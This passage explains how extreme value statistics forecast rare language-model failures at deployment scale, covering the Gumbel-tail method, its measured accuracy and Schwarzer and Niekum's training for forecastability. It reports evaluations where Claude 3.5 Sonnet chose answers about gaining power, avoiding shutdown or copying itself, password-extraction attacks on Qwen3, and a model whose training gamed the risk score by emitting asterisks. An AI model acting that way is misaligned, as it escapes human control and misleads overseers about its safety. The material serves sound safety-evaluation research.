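The guidelines treat unusually small floods differently. Some dry rivers have years with almost no flow, and because the guidelines' method uses logarithms, these near-zero values can strongly affect the curve for large floods. Yet they are weak evidence about large floods, which may come from different processes.

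The 82-year flood record of Orestimba Creek in California shows the problem. *Evaluation of Recommended Revisions to Bulletin 17B* (Cohn, Barth and colleagues, 2019) reports that 12 years had a peak flow of zero and 18 were marked as influential low floods, below 782 cubic feet per second. The floods of interest there are between 4,000 and 15,000 cubic feet per second.

*A generalized Grubbs-Beck test statistic for detecting multiple potentially influential low outliers* (2013) describes a test that identifies the low years. The analyst keeps these years in the record but can enter each one simply as "less than" a certain value, so its exact size no longer affects the curve. Deleting just the 12 zero years would make every large flood look 17% more frequent, because the same number of floods would fall in 70 years instead of 82.

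### Which records may lose weight

The flood guidance suggests that safety evaluators estimating rare, severe failures may ignore the exact values of low scores but must still count those records. A peaks-over-threshold fit already does this, since a record below the threshold affects only the share of records that exceed it.

High scores should keep their full weight unless someone documents an error in the record. If the judge gave a harmless reply a severity of 90, the evaluator should correct the score. If the true severity is known only to be above 50, the evaluator can enter it as "at least 50", like the capped scores in the earlier example. A low weight in a robust fit is a reason to check the record, but is not itself evidence of an error.

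If nobody can check the record, perhaps because the transcript is lost, the evaluator should report the forecast both with and without that record. In the example with 500 exceedances, the one-in-a-million levels would be 38.5 and about 31, each reported with its own confidence interval. The evaluator should plan for the higher level if underestimating the harm would be worse than overestimating it.

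## Forecasting language model failures at deployment scale

For a language model, one score suited to extreme value methods is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model fails when it answers the query once. Two queries that have never produced a harmful answer may have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in 10,000. The highest elicitation probabilities in an evaluation can therefore show a trend before anyone sees a failure. Jones and colleagues based their forecasting method on this idea.

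### The Gumbel-tail method

Let p be the elicitation probability of a query. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m queries in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all queries that score at least that high. For the i-th highest score, S is about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares.
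5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The conversion in step 2 replaces p, which cannot exceed 1, with a score that has no maximum. Without the conversion, the limit at 1 could bend the tail. The score is −2.6 when p is one in a million, 0.4 when p is 50% and 2.3 when p is 90%.

A straight line in step 4 means the scores have an exponential tail, so the method is close to a peaks-over-threshold fit with the shape parameter fixed at zero. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, the limiting distribution of the worst record when the shape is zero. Fixing the shape makes the fit less noisy, but the forecast will be wrong if the true shape is different.

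Jones and colleagues justify the choice by analogy with training, which they offer as intuition rather than proof. A language model's average error on new text falls along a power law as developers use more computing power, and searching through more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The elicitation probability is at least one in a million for the riskiest 1% and at least one in 10,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. For simplicity, the line in this example goes through only these two points.

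| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | −log₁₀ p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 6.00 | −2.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 4.00 | −2.22 |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 0.22% | 2.67 | −1.81 |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 1.7% | 1.78 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.405 to the score, which divides −log₁₀ p by 1.5. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is therefore 1.7%.

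Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, forecast at 1.7% here.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the line gives about one query in 2.6 million.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries, it is about 12%.

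The aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-query risk because small failure probabilities add up across many queries. An ordinary evaluation that collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Deleting the riskiest queries

Now suppose someone deletes the riskiest 1% of queries before the evaluator fits the line, perhaps because they look like outliers. Assume the original line holds down to the riskiest 2%.

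The cutoff for the riskiest 1% of the remaining queries is now the level that 1.99% of the original queries exceeded (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01). On the original line, the elicitation probability at that level is 1.7 in 10 million. The cutoff for the riskiest 0.1% of the remaining queries is the level that 1.099% of the original queries exceeded, where the probability is 7.9 in 10 million.

| | Full data | Top 0.1% deleted | Top 1% deleted |
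|---|---|---|---|
| Level that 1% of queries exceed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Level that 0.1% of queries exceed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Forecast for one query in 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.33% | 0.0011% |

Removing the top 1% makes the forecast about 1,500 times too low. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, about 335 would exceed the risk forecast for the riskiest query.

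Deletion makes the forecast too low because it flattens the line. In the full data, the elicitation probability rises a hundredfold between the two points, but in the cleaned data it rises less than fivefold, and the forecast extends that slower rise. Deleting only the top 0.1%, one query out of 1,000, makes the forecast five times too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues used 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers treated a small random set of these queries as the evaluation and a larger, separate set as the deployment, so they could compare each forecast with the actual result. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

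In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. Researchers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without generating any answers. The sentence's probability understates the risk, because the model could give the same information in other words.

Another set of tests covered misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here the "queries" were about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

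The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What the researchers forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
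| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk, single questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk, groups of ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their main test of worst-query risk, which covered a wider range of sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in that test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

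The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could make an unsafe model look safe. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the log-normal method's by 0.08.

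The advantage was smaller in some of the tests of misaligned actions. When no system prompt in the evaluation gave the misaligned answer a probability above 50%, the average error on single questions was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. For groups of ten questions, the log-normal method's error was slightly smaller in percentage points (6 compared with 7) but larger in orders of magnitude.

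A smaller test came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no riskier than the worst in the evaluation gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. The test covered at most 10,000 deployment queries, and only topics where the model's answers contained the key word fairly rarely at first.

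Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to have a cheap model write many attack queries or an expensive model write fewer for the same cost. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

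### Limits of the method

The forecast depends on ten scores, so it can change a lot from one evaluation set to another. The set may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the linear relationship holds. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest adding uncertainty estimates and testing which extreme value distribution fits. Zhou's false alarm came from 100 exceedances, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on ten scores.

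The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluations. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but generating that many to check would be impractical. The assumption that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution may also fail, because real attackers change their queries when they see how a model responds.

The researchers removed every query that already contained the key word, to simulate attackers who didn't know the answer. This filtering affected the evaluation and deployment sets equally, so comparing them is still fair. But the forecasts don't cover people who know part of the answer and ask about it.

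Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight line may mostly reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset. If so, a line fitted to queries that one model wrote from a fixed recipe may not hold for real users' queries, even if the same model answers both.

Estimating very small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling can also take a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, or using importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues later did. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests that its own estimates of individual probabilities could also be used in the forecast.

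### Three sources of forecast error

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, by Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum, examines why these forecasts go wrong. It divides the error in the forecast score for the riskiest deployment query into three main parts:

error ≈ noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds of input

A positive error means the forecast is too high. The formula also has a remainder, which is small for tails close to exponential but can be large for very heavy or bounded ones.

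**Noise** arises because the method assigns the ten highest scores to fixed positions in the tail, while their true positions vary from sample to sample. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from the scale of the tail, and on average it makes the forecast too high. If the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times larger than the evaluation, the average forecast equals the score expected for the worst query in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one.

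Noise can cause a large error in an individual forecast, even when the tail is exactly straight. For a deployment about 20 times larger than the evaluation, the typical error is 3.2 times the amount the score rises when n grows by a factor of 2.7. In the worked example, the line gives a forecast of 0.4% for one query in 20,000, and an error of that size would change it to about 5% or 0.007%.

**Curvature** in the true tail makes the forecast too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

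**Missing kinds of input** can only lower the forecast. Suppose a kind of query makes up a share ε of all use and is much riskier than the rest. The chance that it is absent from m evaluation queries but present among n deployment queries is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

For a kind that makes up one query in 10,000, an evaluation of 1,000 and a deployment of 100,000, this is about 90%.

Fitting the line to more than ten scores, like lowering a threshold, reduces noise but may increase error from curvature. Schwarzer and Niekum also derive positions for the ten scores that remove the average bias. A generalized Pareto fit can follow some curved tails. None of these changes helps with kinds of input missing from the evaluation.

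### Eleven models on toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the original method on real ChatGPT prompts from WildChat. They calculated the risk score from the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive words. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each test on 200 random samples.

With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

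This is good evidence that forecasts from small samples of real prompts can be much too low. It doesn't show that they usually are, because 44 prompts is a very small evaluation and the factors come from each model's worst deployment size. In another analysis, which used a similar score and the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. An offensive first word is also a narrow measure of harm.

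#### How the researchers filtered the prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum kept the first English user message of each conversation, selected those from conversations that WildChat labels as toxic, and removed exact duplicates. This left 85,601 prompts. Each step changes what the result means:

- Keeping only the first message leaves out failures that develop later in a conversation.
- Selecting toxic conversations makes the results apply to those prompts and not to ordinary use.
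- Removing duplicates counts a popular jailbreak once, however many people sent it.

These choices are suitable for testing the forecasting method, since the evaluation and deployment samples came from the same filtered set, but not for estimating how often the models use offensive words in deployment.

The researchers used a July 2024 version of WildChat with 1,039,785 conversations. The current standard release has 837,989 and excludes toxic conversations, so anyone who repeated the test with it would find none of the relevant prompts. They would need the full version, which has restricted access.

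### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly fit the line to a small random sample from a large set of inputs, measure how badly it predicts the highest scores in the rest, and adjust the model to reduce that error. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a failure from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each training update that would raise an input's risk score. An update can still raise some scores indirectly, so the researchers also measured risk after training.

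The method was tested on a password game, in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 57 before training and about 1.8 after it.

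Training the model directly to keep the password secret lowered the highest risk by about as much, but reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of less than 6. Correcting the original model's forecasts with a formula learned from other passwords also reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated maze with rare traps, however, the new method was no better than training the agent to do well. It improved the forecast by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for that training.

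Results on real prompts were more modest. A gentler version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error of forecasts on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2, which means the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by about 44%. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts kept out of training, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

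#### The risk of training against a measure

Training a model to do well on a safety measure can make it stop working, as happened in the first training runs on WildChat. The forecast improved in all 12 runs, and the highest measured risk fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude on average, depending on model size. But most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks.

The penalty for changing ordinary behaviour was applied to the wrong token, at the start of the model's hidden reasoning, while the risk score was measured at the start of its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method, although they would look successful judged only by the risk score and the forecast error.

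A model can also learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. In the password game, the score covered only the first token, so a trained model could have revealed the password later in its reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 full replies from each of three versions of Qwen3-4B. The original version revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. Neither the version trained for forecastability nor the one trained directly for secrecy revealed it in any reply.

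That check is reassuring for the prompts it covered. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 8,064 replies would still be consistent with a leak rate as high as about 4 per 10,000. The true limit is higher because there were four replies to each prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend testing any model trained this way with measurements that were not used in its training.

### What no forecaster can predict

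Suppose the rare phrase in the earlier chatbot example appears in one query in 10,000 and always causes a failure. If the evaluation doesn't contain the phrase, the chatbot produces the same elicitation probabilities as one without the flaw. Any forecast based on these probabilities must therefore be the same for both, although the flawed chatbot will fail about ten more times in every 100,000 queries.

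No statistical method can predict a kind of failure if the evaluation set contains no information about it. Training for forecastability doesn't remove this limit. It worked in the password game because the training data included the rare attacks, so the researchers could measure and correct the errors those attacks caused. If the phrase were missing from the training data too, training would not specifically correct the model's response to it.

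Forecasts can also fail when the evaluation and deployment data look similar overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of risk scores can be almost identical by common statistical measures of distance and still have very different extremes. In their construction, a deployment of n inputs contains only about two from a much riskier group. As n grows, those two inputs have almost no effect on the overall distance, but they determine the worst case.

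With a random sample, an evaluator can reduce the chance of missing a risky kind of input by collecting more data. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 30,000 queries would reduce the chance of missing the phrase from 90% to 5%. If a cleaning rule deletes every query that contains the phrase, the chance of missing it is 100%, however many queries the evaluator collects.

An evaluator who knows roughly how much the evaluation and deployment data differ can adjust the forecast. If the share of deployment queries above any high score is at most five times the share in the evaluation, the evaluator can make the forecast for five times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 4.6%. The adjustment fails when cleaning has removed a risky kind of query completely, because multiplying that kind's share of the evaluation, which is now zero, has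 no effect.
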